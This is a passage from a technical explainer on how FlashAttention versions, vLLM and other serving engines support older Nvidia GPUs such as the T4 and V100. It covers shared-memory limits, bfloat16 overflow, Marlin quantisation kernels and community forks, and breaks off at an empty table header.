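Hopper needed a more thorough redesign, because version 2 reached only 35% of the H100's maximum speed. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) used Hopper's Tensor Memory Accelerator, which copies whole tiles after a single thread has started the transfer, and a new matrix instruction, WGMMA, which 128 threads issue together. WGMMA can read its inputs directly from shared memory and runs in the background. Some threads in the kernel only load data, while two other groups take turns, so that one computes its softmax while the Tensor Cores multiply matrices for the other.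 In one test, taking turns raised the speed from 570 to 620–640 TFLOP/s. With 8-bit numbers, another Hopper feature, version 3 came close to 1,200 TFLOP/s.

Version 2 also runs on the H100, so comparing it with version 3 on that card gives a rough idea of how much the new features help. Shah and colleagues found version 3 to be 1.5 to 2 times as fast as version 2 in the forward pass, the part of the computation that produces a model's output. Software that doesn't use the new instructions still works on an H100, but it is slower.

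Data-centre Blackwell cards have yet another design. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) describes how each matrix instruction produces a 128 × 128 block of results, twice the area of Hopper's, and writes it to tensor memory, a new 256 KB store in each multiprocessor. Hopper has to keep these results in registers, so Blackwell has more registers free for the softmax. The paper concentrates on Blackwell, but the package's PyPI page, *Flash Attention CUTE (CUDA Template Engine) implementation*, lists both Hopper and Blackwell.

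These special instructions also break compatibility with newer cards. Version 3 does not work on Blackwell, which no longer has WGMMA, as PyTorch explained when it adopted version 4 for its own attention tool. PTX code normally runs on later generations, but Nvidia's guide makes an exception for code compiled to use architecture-specific features, which began with compute capability 9.0. Such code runs only on the exact compute capability named in the build. Some kernels do not run on every Blackwell card either. The consumer RTX 5090 lacks the B200's tensor memory path, so it needs different kernels, according to *MpFA* (2026), which presents an attention kernel for the data-centre cards.

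An older GPU would gain little from some of the newer techniques even if it could run them. Zadouri and colleagues count the clock cycles that one multiprocessor needs for a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys with a head dimension of 128. A B200 needs 1,024 cycles for the matrix multiplications and another 1,024 for the exponentials in the softmax, so doing both at once can save up to half the time. The H100's Tensor Cores are half as fast per cycle, so it needs 2,048 cycles for the matrix multiplications and still 1,024 for the exponentials. A V100 multiprocessor performs 1,024 matrix operations per cycle, an eighth of the B200's rate, but computes exponentials as fast per cycle as the newer cards. By the same method, it needs 8,192 cycles for the matrix multiplications and 1,024 for the exponentials, so doing both at once would save at most about 11% of the time. This estimate leaves out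 memory traffic and other arithmetic, but it suggests that a simple kernel can serve a V100 fairly well.

### Do the tiles fit on an older card?

The size of shared memory limits which tiles a kernel can use. Take a head dimension of 128 and 16-bit numbers, which take up two bytes each:

| Tile | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 128 × 128 | 32 KiB |
| Keys | 64 × 128 | 16 KiB |
| Values | 64 × 128 | 16 KiB |
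| Total | 32,768 | 64 KiB |

The scores and the running output can stay in registers. They take up 96 KiB as 32-bit numbers, and every generation from Turing to Blackwell in Nvidia's guide has 256 KiB of registers per multiprocessor.

With only one set of key and value tiles, the threads must wait after each step while the next tiles load. Many kernels avoid this by double buffering, loading the next keys and values into a second set of tiles while the threads work on the first. The second set adds 32 KiB, bringing the total to 96 KiB.

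Nvidia limits how much shared memory one thread block can use. The limits below come from its programming guide, except the V100's, which comes from Nvidia's *Volta Tuning Guide* because the current programming guide no longer covers Volta. (Nvidia writes KB in these tables but counts 1,024 bytes to the KB.)

| GPU | Limit per thread block | Left over with single tiles (64 KiB) | Left over with double buffering (96 KiB) |
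|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (Volta) | 96 KiB | 32 KiB | 0 |
| T4, RTX 20 series (Turing) | 64 KiB | 0 | Does not fit |
| A100 (Ampere) | 163 KiB | 99 KiB | 67 KiB |
| RTX 30 series (Ampere) | 99 KiB | 35 KiB | 3 KiB |

Shared memory is tightest on Turing, where the basic tiles fill it completely and leave no room for double buffering at this size. The V100 is older but has 50% more, so lack of shared memory can't explain why FlashAttention version 1 supported Turing and not Volta. A likelier reason is that Volta's Tensor Cores use a different matrix instruction, which works on smaller blocks than Turing's, so the developers would have had to write that part of the kernel separately.

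The A100's larger shared memory also lets one thread block compute while another waits for data. Each A100 multiprocessor has 164 KiB of shared memory in total, enough for two blocks with 64 KiB each, while a Turing multiprocessor has room for only one. Turing would benefit most from double buffering, but it is the only card in the table without enough shared memory for it.

A programmer can get around this with smaller tiles. If the key and value tiles have 32 rows instead of 64, each takes 8 KiB, and two sets of them plus the queries take exactly 64 KiB. Reducing the query tile to 64 rows also saves memory, but this doubles the number of query tiles, and the GPU has to read all the keys and values once for each query tile.

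Tile sizes are fixed in the compiled kernel, so a kernel can fail on a card that could run it with different sizes. Dao warns that if the tiles need more shared memory than the GPU has, "the kernel cannot run at all". On an A100, a developer could double-buffer key and value tiles of 128 rows each, bringing total shared memory use to 160 KiB, but no other card in the table could launch that kernel. Recompiling it with the same tile sizes would not help, so a developer would have to choose and test new ones. Dao tuned the sizes by hand for each head dimension.

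These limits have also affected some officially supported cards. According to PyPI's *Flash Attention* page for version 2, training with head dimensions above 192 requires an A100, an H100 or one of their export variants. The developers later got a head dimension of 256 to work on consumer cards, as long as the model doesn't use dropout, which randomly switches off some values during training. The cards had no more memory than before, so the limit was partly due to programming.

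### Hardware requirements and the developers' choices

An older GPU cannot acquire a missing instruction, but a different kernel can often do the same calculation without it.

| Requirement | Where it comes from | What an older GPU can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor memory in version 4 | Data-centre Blackwell hardware | Run a kernel for its own generation |
| Bulk copies and WGMMA in version 3 | Hopper hardware | Run a kernel for its own generation |
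| 8-bit floating-point numbers | Ada and Hopper hardware | Use 16-bit numbers, which take more memory and time |
| bfloat16 | Ampere hardware | Convert to FP16, at the risk of overflow |
| Asynchronous copies | Ampere hardware | Load data through registers |
| Large tiles | The developers' tuning | Use smaller tiles |
| Ampere as the minimum for FP16 attention | The developers' code | Run a port |

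FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 would need such extensive changes to run on a V100 or T4 that they would effectively be different kernels. Shah and colleagues say the FlashAttention-3 algorithm is not tied to Hopper and would work on any GPU with good enough asynchronous execution and low-precision arithmetic. This is little help to owners of the V100 (Volta) and T4 (Turing), which have neither asynchronous copies nor 8-bit floating-point units.

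For version 2, the obstacle seems to have been software rather than hardware. Stanford CRFM's *FlashAttention-2* (2023), the announcement of that version, explains that the code was completely rewritten using CUTLASS 3.x and its core library CuTe, Nvidia's open-source building blocks for matrix kernels. The rewrite made the kernels faster, but Turing support had to be added again. On the package page for version 2.8.3, the developers still described that support as "coming soon" and told owners of Turing cards to use version 1 in the meantime, which suggests they did not think the hardware made it impossible.

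The developers had good reasons to support newer GPUs first. Dao named the H100 as the immediate next step after version 2, and Zadouri and colleagues note that most AI computing takes place on data-centre GPUs and that the industry has moved quickly to Blackwell. The small group behind FlashAttention had another kernel to write for each new GPU generation. Dao and colleagues had already listed this limitation in 2022, writing that their method needed a new CUDA kernel for each new form of attention and that these kernels might not transfer between GPU architectures.

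### Ports to Turing and Volta

Two programmers have written kernels similar to FlashAttention's for cards older than Ampere and published their code on GitHub. Their work is the best test of whether such kernels need Ampere or newer GPUs.

The first port is ssiu's *flash-attention-turing*, and the official FlashAttention README now links to it for owners of Turing cards. It supports the forward pass and the backward pass, which computes the gradients for training. It works with head dimensions of 64 and 128, batches of texts with different lengths, and causal masks, which stop each token from using later ones. It also supports grouped-query attention, a common way to save memory in which several query heads share the same keys and values.

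The port shows that FlashAttention can run on Turing without asynchronous copies and with less than half the A100's shared memory. ssiu tested it with CUDA 12.4 and PyTorch 2.5.1 and 2.8.0. The README includes benchmarks of the backward pass for both head dimensions. Because the port doesn't support every feature yet, its functions take different arguments from those in the official package, and programs written for that package may need changes.

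The Turing port still lacks dropout, local masks (which restrict each token to a window of nearby tokens), and a function for working with a KV cache. The missing cache function matters more than the other two to anyone running a chatbot. A model generates an answer one token at a time and stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in this cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Each step has only one new query, so large query tiles don't help, and the speed depends mainly on how fast the GPU can read the cache. The official package has had a separate kernel for this since version 2.2. The Turing port is therefore most useful for training and for processing a long prompt, and a serving engine needs another kernel to generate the answer.

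ai-bond's *FlashAttention for unsupported Tesla v100*, usually called flash-attention-v100 after its repository, supports the V100. The programmer wrote it from scratch to learn how FlashAttention works. It has forward and backward kernels, and users can choose the block size for the matrix multiplications, including the 8 × 8 × 4 blocks that suit Volta's Tensor Cores. Its debug mode can check for infinite or invalid numbers at each stage, which is useful on a card that the official developers don't test.

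The Volta port's README recommends CUDA 12.9 and PyTorch 2.10, which is four releases behind version 2.14. The package installs under the official name, flash_attn, with the version number 2.8.3. Programs that look for FlashAttention will therefore find it without code changes, but they may then call a function that the port doesn't have.

The port shows that FlashAttention can run on a V100, but its README gives no speed measurements. The V100 has more shared memory than the T4 and much faster main memory. Both should help, but a kernel written as a learning exercise may not make full use of either. A V100 owner would need to time the port against PyTorch's own attention before relying on it, preferably with the head dimension and text lengths their model uses.

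## What does a serving engine lose on a pre-Ampere GPU?

vLLM still installs on Turing cards such as the T4 and the RTX 2080 Ti, and it can serve many language models on them. Its stated minimum, compute capability 7.5, applies only to the package as a whole. Many features inside vLLM have a higher minimum of their own, and a user may not find this out until a particular model runs slowly or fails to start.

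On a pre-Ampere GPU, vLLM has slower substitutes for some features that give the same result, but it stops with an error when a feature has no substitute. The table shows the main cases in late 2026. The minimums for attention come from the 24 November version of vLLM's documentation page *Attention Backend Feature Support*.

| Feature | Minimum compute capability | On a Turing card |
|---|---|---|
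| FlashAttention 2 | 8.0 | vLLM uses a Triton kernel |
| FlashInfer attention | 8.0 | vLLM uses a Triton kernel |
| bfloat16 arithmetic | 8.0 | The model runs in FP16 and may overflow |
| Fast kernels for 4-bit integer weights | 7.5 | They work |
| Fast kernels for MXFP4 weights | 8.0 | None available |
| 8-bit floating-point arithmetic | 8.9 | Weights stay in 8 bits, arithmetic uses 16 |
| Latent attention | Apparently 8.0 | Probably fails on the prompt |
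| Sparse latent attention | 9.0 | Error |

### Attention kernels

vLLM contains several interchangeable attention implementations, called backends. When a user starts a model, vLLM goes through them in order of preference. It checks each one against the GPU's compute capability, the model's number format and the size of its attention heads, and uses the first that passes. If none passes, vLLM stops and lists the reasons. A user can also name a backend, but vLLM then reports an error if that backend doesn't fit, and does not look for another.

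vLLM's documentation gives one order of preference for attention backends on data-centre Blackwell cards and another for Ampere and Hopper, but none for Turing. On Ampere and Hopper, FlashAttention comes first, then FlashInfer (a library of attention kernels for serving engines), then Triton. If vLLM uses the same order on a T4, which is a Turing card, the first two fail the check and vLLM chooses Triton. Triton is a language for writing GPU kernels in Python. Its compiler produces machine code on the user's own computer, so this backend doesn't depend on which GPU generations the maintainers compiled the wheel for.

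vLLM supported FlashInfer on Turing GPUs until some time in 2026. The vLLM code in *flashinfer deep dive* (2026), a January blog post, accepts compute capabilities from 7.5, which is Turing's, to 12.1. In June, vLLM still listed 7.x for FlashInfer, but the November page starts at 8.x.

The Triton backend is unlikely to disappear soon, because the maintainers need it for other hardware. It is the default on AMD cards (vLLM, 2026) and the fallback when other libraries fail to load. Even A100 owners use it for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, because vLLM's FlashAttention 2 backend can't handle the models' attention sinks, which are extra entries in the softmax that absorb some of the weight. The Triton backend can also store the KV cache as 8-bit or 4-bit integers, which the FlashAttention 2 backend can't do.

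The speed a T4 loses by using Triton is hard to estimate because nobody can time the official FlashAttention 2 on a T4, and a result from an A100 would not carry over reliably to such different hardware.

The documentation lists the minimum for Triton as "Any", but this doesn't prove that Triton works on every card. vLLM generates the table from checks in its code, so "Any" means only that no check excludes a card. The entry for a backend called b12x is also "Any", although the text below the table limits it to two Blackwell variants, compute capabilities 12.0 and 12.1.

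A model can also fail after passing the checks. Until January 2026, vLLM chose the wrong backend on Turing cards for cross-attention, which speech-recognition models such as Whisper use to relate their text to the audio. The model then stopped with a "not implemented" error. vLLM (2026) fixed this by specifying the attention type when selecting a backend. A routine test of Whisper on a T4 would probably have caught the bug.

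### The V1 engine and older cards

The engine is the part of vLLM that schedules requests, manages the KV cache and runs the model. The maintainers announced a new one, V1, in January 2025, because the old engine, V0, had become too complex to extend easily. They made V1 the default in vLLM 0.8.0 that March.

At first, vLLM's new V1 engine did not run on GPUs below compute capability 8.0. On a T4 or V100, vLLM printed a warning and fell back to V0, which used an older attention library, XFormers. Owners could still serve models, but without V1's improvements.

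The minimum probably comes from how V1 groups its work. V1 treats prompt and answer tokens alike, so one batch might contain 500 tokens from a new prompt and one token each from 20 answers in progress. According to PyTorch's *Enabling vLLM V1 on AMD GPUs with Triton*, only the CUDA version of FlashAttention could handle such mixed batches at first. This kept V1 off AMD cards, and it would have kept V1 off Turing and Volta too, since FlashAttention 2 needs Ampere or newer. Developers at AMD, IBM Research and Red Hat then wrote the Triton backend to get V1 running on AMD hardware, which also benefited owners of old Nvidia cards.

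vLLM 0.10.2, released in September 2025, made the V1 engine available on older cards. One change added support for GPUs with compute capability below 8.0 and for 32-bit numbers, and another enabled FP16 on pre-Ampere cards. The next release, in October, removed V0, according to vLLM's release notes. Older cards therefore always had a working engine, but only 0.10.2 gave them both V0 and V1. vLLM 0.12.0 also removed the XFormers backend.

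The move to V1 brought older cards both gains and losses. Wherever possible, V1 turns on chunked prefill by default, which splits a long prompt into pieces so that other users' answers don't stall while the GPU processes it. In mid-2025, vLLM still listed this feature as unavailable on Volta, though Turing had it. CUDA graphs, recorded sequences of kernel launches that the GPU can replay quickly, take up more memory in V1 than in V0, according to vLLM's V1 guide. The difference matters more on a T4 with 16 GB than on an A100 with 80 GB. A user who has trouble with V1 on an old card can now go back to V0 only by using a version of vLLM from 2025.

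### Models in bfloat16

On a Turing card, vLLM can convert a bfloat16 model to FP16 when it loads the weights. The two formats divide their 16 bits differently between range and precision:

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest number | Gap between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | Up to 0.1% |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | Up to 0.8% |
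| FP32 | 8 | 23 | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | Up to 0.00001% |

The weights usually fit into FP16 because most of them are small. The activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, can be too large. If a layer multiplies 400 by 200, bfloat16 stores the result as 79,872, which is close enough to 80,000 for a language model. In FP16 the result is out of range, and the GPU records it as infinity.

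If a later step divides this infinity by another infinity or subtracts one from the other, the result is NaN ("not a number"). Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the next matrix multiplication spreads it to all the values for that token. Attention then spreads it to every later token that attends to that one. The GPU reports no error because these are all valid operations, and the user sees only gibberish or an empty answer.

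Whether FP16 overflows depends on the model and sometimes on the prompt. If a model's activations stay well below 65,504, FP16 should work as well as bfloat16, with smaller rounding errors. An owner can check by running the same long, varied prompts in FP16 on the older card and in bfloat16 on a newer one, then comparing the answers. A few short test questions could miss the problem.

Running the model in FP32 avoids the overflow, and V1 and the Triton backend both accept FP32 on older cards. But FP32 is practical only for small models, because a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 GB, too much for a T4, and Turing's Tensor Cores can't process FP32.

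### Compressed weights and 8-bit numbers

Quantisation means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. With 4-bit weights, the same 7-billion-parameter model shrinks from 14 GB in FP16 to about 3.5 GB, which leaves most of a T4's memory for the KV cache. The GPU must still multiply those weights by 16-bit activations, so it needs a kernel that expands them to 16 bits as it multiplies.

vLLM's fast kernels for this are called Marlin. In 2025, vLLM's *Supported Hardware* listed them for Ampere and newer cards only. Turing had other kernels for GPTQ and AWQ, two common methods of choosing the 4-bit values, while Volta had them only for GPTQ.

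In December 2025, jinzhen-lin (2025) submitted a version of Marlin for Turing. It replaces Ampere's asynchronous copies with ordinary ones. Turing also lacks the matrix instruction Marlin uses on newer cards, but it has one that does half the work, so the Turing version issues it twice. This is further evidence that the Ampere minimum for such kernels came largely from the code. Red Hat's *Supported AI accelerator model quantization formats* now mentions Marlin kernels on the T4, which suggests that users have received the change. Red Hat still recommends Ampere or newer for 4-bit integer weights.

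jinzhen-lin's benchmark on an RTX 2080 Ti compares Marlin with PyTorch's ordinary FP16 multiplication. The results below are for a weight matrix of 4,096 × 4,096. The last column is for a variant that also reduces the activations to 8-bit integers.

| Tokens processed at once | Speed-up with 16-bit activations | Speed-up with 8-bit activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 64 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
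| 128 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 1,024 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 4,096 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

With one token, the GPU spends most of its time reading weights from memory, so it helps that 4-bit weights are a quarter of the size. Compression helps less with thousands of tokens, because arithmetic then takes up most of the time. A chatbot with a few users would therefore gain most. These figures cover a single matrix multiplication, so context length doesn't apply, and a whole model would speed up by less because it also has to compute attention. The comparison is with uncompressed weights, so it doesn't show how much slower Turing's earlier 4-bit kernels were.

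The Turing version gives up some numerical safety for speed. A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, and Turing's Tensor Cores run twice as fast when they keep the running total in FP16 instead of FP32. jinzhen-lin chose FP16 on Turing and left the other generations unchanged, arguing that an overflow along the way is very unlikely if the final result fits. An overflow is still possible. For example, 60,000 + 10,000 − 20,000 equals 50,000, which fits in FP16, but the running total reaches 70,000 and overflows. The argument is plausible for most models, but the submission includes only timings and no accuracy tests. Overflow is most likely in models that already come close to the FP16 limit.

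On Turing GPUs, Marlin accepts GPTQ, AWQ, FP8 and NVFP4 weights, but not MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format whose kernel needs bfloat16 activations. OpenAI published gpt-oss with most of its weights in MXFP4. A Turing owner therefore has a suitable attention kernel for gpt-oss but no Marlin kernel for the published weights, and needs either another kernel or a copy of the model in a different format.

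Turing and Ampere cards cannot calculate in FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format. Red Hat gives compute capability 8.9 as the minimum for this. On a T4 or an A100, Marlin can still store the weights in FP8 and expand them to 16 bits for the arithmetic, which saves memory but does not provide FP8's faster multiplication.

Turing's Tensor Cores can multiply 8-bit integers directly, and vLLM's *Compression Schemes* recommends this format, INT8, for cards below 8.9. The owner has to find an INT8 copy of the model or make one, which involves running sample texts through the original to calibrate the weights. (The recommendation extends to Volta and Pascal, but vLLM's hardware table from 2025 shows no INT8 support on Volta.)

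### Latent and sparse attention

Some recent models use forms of attention that the general kernels do not cover. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, designed multi-head latent attention to shrink the KV cache. A model that uses it stores one compressed vector per token in each layer, which all the heads share. In DeepSeek-V3 this vector has 576 numbers, while separate keys and values for its 128 heads would take about 41,000.

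vLLM uses one kernel to read the prompt and another to generate the answer. For generating the answer, it has a Triton kernel with no listed minimum. For reading the prompt, it considers only FlashAttention on cards other than data-centre Blackwell ones. The November table lists "Any" here too, but the June version specifies FlashAttention 2 for cards older than Hopper, and that needs 8.0. A Turing card therefore seems to have a kernel for the answer but none for the prompt, and the model would probably fail on its first request.

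DeepSeek-V3.2 adds sparse attention, in which a small extra network, the indexer, scores the earlier tokens and the main attention reads only those with the highest scores. This greatly reduces computation on long texts. Every Nvidia backend that vLLM marks as supporting sparse latent attention requires Hopper or Blackwell, and the Triton kernel for latent attention doesn't support the sparse version. This excludes Ampere cards such as the A100 as well as older cards such as the T4.

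### Do new models need Hopper or Blackwell?

Several open-weight models that vLLM's maintainers added in 2026 depend on kernels of this kind. DeepSeek V4 has two backends for Nvidia cards, one of which requires Blackwell. The other builds on the FlashMLA library, and its compute capability is listed as "Any", but the general FlashMLA backends on the same page require Hopper or data-centre Blackwell, so the real minimum is probably 9.0. DeepSeek V4.1 has a similar pair, plus a third backend that requires data-centre Blackwell.

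It is less clear whether older cards can run MiniMax M3, from the Chinese company MiniMax. Its attention mechanism scores blocks of the KV cache and reads only the highest-scoring ones. vLLM lists no minimum compute capability for the backend that does this, but the cache must be in bfloat16 or FP8, and Turing has hardware support for neither. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, has its own backend for data-centre Blackwell GPUs. This backend may only be a faster alternative to the general latent-attention kernels, in which case it would not exclude older cards.

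Other new models are easier to run on old GPUs. Google's Gemma 4 processes images with a kind of attention that FlashAttention doesn't support in vLLM. On Hopper and Blackwell, vLLM combines a Triton kernel for images with a faster one for text. The Triton backend can handle both images and text alone, so Gemma 4 should run on a T4 if it works in FP16. When vLLM 0.17.0 added the Qwen3.5 family in March 2026, the release notes listed no minimum GPU, even though these models replace some of their attention with a newer mechanism called gated delta networks.

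Older cards thus tend not to support new models that change how attention works, but they can usually run models with conventional attention by falling back on Triton. Models that change attention seem to be getting more common. Between June and November 2026, vLLM's list of latent-attention backends for generating answers gained six for Nvidia cards. Five require Hopper or Blackwell, and the sixth uses FlashAttention 4, which targets the same two generations.

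For now, the missing kernels for latent and sparse attention have a limited effect on Turing owners, because many of the models that use these methods are far too large for their cards. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so its weights alone would fill 42 T4s even at 8 bits each. The missing kernels will matter more if developers adopt latent or sparse attention in models small enough to fit on a single T4.

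### SGLang and TensorRT-LLM

Other serving engines also have better support for newer cards. According to the blog post *Attention Backends Deep Dive*, SGLang, an open-source rival to vLLM, defaults to FlashInfer on Ampere and Ada, FlashAttention 3 on Hopper and an Nvidia kernel on the B200, with Triton as the portable fallback. Nvidia's table of quantisation formats for its own engine, TensorRT-LLM, starts with Ampere, so it lists no option for compressed weights on Turing.

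Hugging Face's engine, text-generation-inference, also lost a feature by falling back. In *Improve support for GPUs with capability < 8*, its developers switched models that couldn't use FlashInfer to the first version of FlashAttention on older cards. They also had to turn off prefix caching, which lets a server reuse its work when several prompts begin with the same text. Without it, a chatbot with a long set of standing instructions has to process them again for every request.

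## Can community forks keep older GPUs running current models?

Several programmers maintain community forks of vLLM for GPUs that its official developers have dropped or no longer optimise for. With the best of these forks, a V100 owner can serve a language model released in August 2026 to a handful of people, and it will produce answers faster than they can read them. But the choice of models is narrow. The most recent forks concentrate on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and none of them lists a model with sparse attention.

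### Two forks for the V100

The most complete fork is 1CatAI's *1Cat-vLLM*, which serves Qwen models on V100s with 32 GB of memory. Its GitHub page gives settings for five combinations of model and hardware. All five use 4-bit AWQ weights and allow a context of 262,144 tokens (256K), counting both prompt and answer.

| Model | V100s | Weights at 4 bits | Requests at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 13.5 GB | 1 |
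| Qwen3.6-27B with multi-token prediction | 4 | 13.5 GB | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with multi-token prediction | 2 | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | 17.5 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 4 | 61 GB | 1 |

The sizes assume half a byte per parameter. Real files are larger because some layers stay in 16 bits. The last two models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token. The first uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters, and the second uses 10 billion of its 122 billion.

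In 2025, vLLM's official hardware table listed no AWQ support for Volta, so 1CatAI adapted kernels from TurboMind, the engine inside LMDeploy, another open-source serving project. It also added an attention backend for the V100 that handles both processing prompts and generating answers. 1CatAI publishes prebuilt wheels, so users don't have to compile any of this.

The design of the Qwen models makes long contexts easier to fit in memory. Qwen3.8-27B is a newer model from the same line, and only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention, according to *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4*, philbert440's page for a compressed version. The other 48 use gated delta networks, which keep a summary of the earlier text in a fixed amount of memory. The KV cache therefore grows only a quarter as fast as it would if every layer used ordinary attention.

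With most of 1CatAI's settings, the fork handles one request at a time, so a second user has to wait for the first answer to finish. The fork reserves memory for one very long conversation instead of many shorter ones, and 1CatAI advises owners to keep this limit until they have measured their own workload. The first request after a restart can take one to three minutes while the software compiles kernels and records CUDA graphs. The settings are for text only, and the fork's FP8 support is experimental.

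philbert440 measured the fork's speed on two V100s, using version 1.2.2, Qwen3.8-27B with 4-bit weights and a context of 32,768 tokens. A single request ran at about 54 tokens per second, averaged over ten runs. Four simultaneous requests reached about 170 tokens per second in total, or 43 each, so sharing the cards cost each user only a fifth of the speed. Qwen3.8 normally reasons before it answers, and 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 37 seconds at the single-request speed.

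Reaching these speeds took some trial and error. On V100s without NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between cards, philbert440 found that the model ran about four times slower when direct transfers between the cards were left on. A wrong setting for CUDA graphs cut the combined speed of four requests to about a third. An owner who made either mistake could easily blame the old hardware. philbert440 tested quality much less thoroughly than speed, using only three school mathematics problems and some checks on images and long texts. These tests would detect gibberish but not a small loss of accuracy.

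The second V100 fork, GooseLLM, builds on 1Cat-vLLM and swaps in the attention kernel that ai-bond wrote to learn how FlashAttention works. haohervchb's *GooseLLM* gives launch commands for Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on four V100s, again with a 256K context and one request at a time. The fork has no ready-made releases, so users have to compile it or build a container. haohervchb directs anyone who wants "production-ready" optimisations to 1CatAI, so GooseLLM is mainly of interest to people who want to experiment with V100 kernels.

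### Forks for Turing, Pascal and AMD cards

The official vLLM still supports Turing, so owners of Turing cards use forks to gain speed or features. One fork, maintained by weicj, is built for a specific machine with two 22 GB RTX 2080 Ti cards joined by NVLink. Nvidia sold this card with 11 GB, and the 22 GB versions are aftermarket modifications. SourcePulse's *vLLM-2080Ti-Definitive*, a profile of the project, reports over 100 tokens per second for a single request to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in FP8. It describes support for Qwen3.6-27B as mature and for Google's Gemma 4 31B as experimental.

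According to the same profile, other Turing cards need further testing. T4 owners can use official vLLM code instead. *vLLM Kaggle validated binaries* offers a build of version 0.18.1 tested on two T4s with a small Qwen2.5 model. vLLM selected its Triton attention backend on these cards, as expected from its checks.

sasha0552's *vllm-ci* project provided scripts that automatically built the latest vLLM source code for Pascal cards. The scripts left out the kernels for all other GPUs, which made the builds faster and the wheels smaller. They also built a modified version of Triton. This approach takes little work compared with maintaining a full fork, as long as a small patch is enough, but it depends on the official code staying compatible with Pascal. sasha0552 archived the project in August 2024 and named pascal-pkgs-ci as its successor.

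The vllm-gfx906 fork supports AMD's MI50, MI60 and Radeon VII. Its maintainer, nlzy, calls it "just a passion project shared for fun" in *vLLM for gfx906* and asks people not to rely on it when buying GPUs. It works best with models in GPTQ or AWQ format, while compressed mixture-of-experts models run slowly. nlzy reports speeds only as improvements over earlier versions, such as a gain of about 90% in text generation speed for uncompressed models in September 2025.

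nlzy's update log also records a numerical problem of the kind that can affect Turing cards. In April 2025, some Qwen2 models on the MI50 produced endless exclamation marks. nlzy applied a temporary fix, and two days later changed a matrix kernel to keep its running totals in FP32 instead of FP16 to prevent overflow. The MI50 has an instruction that makes this fast. jinzhen-lin made the opposite choice for the Turing version of Marlin.

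### Can two RTX 2080 Tis generate 100 tokens per second?

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can answer a single request, because the GPU has to read all the weights each time it runs the model. Each RTX 2080 Ti can read 616 GB per second, so two cards that each hold half the model can read about 1,230 GB per second together. A 27-billion-parameter model in FP8 takes up at least 27 GB. The cards can therefore run it at most about 46 times per second, or about 46 tokens per second if each run produces one token.

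The fork can exceed this limit by producing several tokens per run. It uses multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which a small extra part of the model guesses the next few tokens. vLLM (2026) calls the general method "draft-and-verify", and it works as follows:

1. The small part of the model guesses, for example, the next three tokens.
2. The full model checks all three guesses in a single run. This takes little longer than generating one token, because the GPU still reads the weights only once.
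3. The engine keeps the correct guesses up to the first mistake and discards the rest.
4. The full model supplies the token after the last correct guess, so even a run with no correct guesses produces one token.

Checking the guesses preserves the full model's output behaviour, so the speedup does not reduce quality. The size of the speedup depends on how predictable the text is. 1CatAI notes that the model accepts few guesses on some prompts, and the V100 then generates text much more slowly.

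The table shows how much data the two RTX 2080 Tis would have to read to reach 100 tokens per second with 27 GB of weights.

| Tokens per run | Runs per second | Data read per second | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2,700 GB | 219% |
| 2 | 50 | 1,350 GB | 110% |
| 2.5 | 40 | 1,080 GB | 88% |
| 3 | 33 | 900 GB | 73% |
| 3.4 | 29 | 794 GB | 64% |

Tests of similar models suggest that 2.5 to 3.4 tokens per run is realistic. FriendliAI's *Usage with vLLM* reports this range for a variant of Qwen3.6-27B in FP8 that guesses four tokens ahead. In one measurement, the full model accepted the first guess 81% of the time, the second 65%, the third 51% and the fourth 42%. Every run also produces one token besides the accepted guesses, so the average was 1 + 0.81 + 0.65 + 0.51 + 0.42 = 3.39 tokens. philbert440 measured 2.25 to 2.46 tokens per run on V100s with only two guesses.

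In practice, no program uses all of a card's memory bandwidth. A V100 can read 900 GB per second, and Max73333 measured 37 to 40 tokens per second on one without multi-token prediction, in *Qwen3.8-27B-GPTQ-Int4-V100*. The 4-bit weights take up at least 13.5 GB, so this test used at least 56 to 60% of the bandwidth. If weicj's fork also uses 60%, the two RTX 2080 Tis would generate about 68 tokens per second if each run of the model produces 2.5 tokens, and about 93 if it produces 3.4.

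Multi-token prediction can therefore explain 100 tokens per second, but probably only on predictable text and with very efficient kernels. Two other results suggest that this speed is a best case. In a thread on Nvidia's forum, *What's the best speed we can get with Qwen 3.6 27B*, a user found that multi-token prediction made the model at most 1.94 times as fast. With that gain, the two RTX 2080 Tis would reach only 88 tokens per second even if they used their full bandwidth. FriendliAI measured only about 86 tokens per second on an RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, which has about 45% more bandwidth than the two older cards combined.

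A buyer comparing second-hand cards should expect about 70 to 90 tokens per second in FP8. The cards could reach 100 more easily with 4-bit weights, which halve the data to read. For comparison, *A vLLM Docker Compose recipe for running Qwen 3.6 27B* reports about 100 tokens per second on two RTX 3090s, which have about 50% more bandwidth.

philbert440's V100 results are well within the hardware's limits. At 54 tokens per second and 2.46 tokens per run, the model runs 22 times per second and reads at most about 420 GB per second, less than a quarter of what two V100s can deliver. Max73333's single V100 ran its model almost twice as often. Two cards must exchange results within every layer, and philbert440's pair apparently has no NVLink, which may explain much of the difference. V100s in a server with NVLink could well be faster.

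### Old versions, borrowed code and few maintainers

| Fork | Target card | Maintainer | Software | Latest known activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
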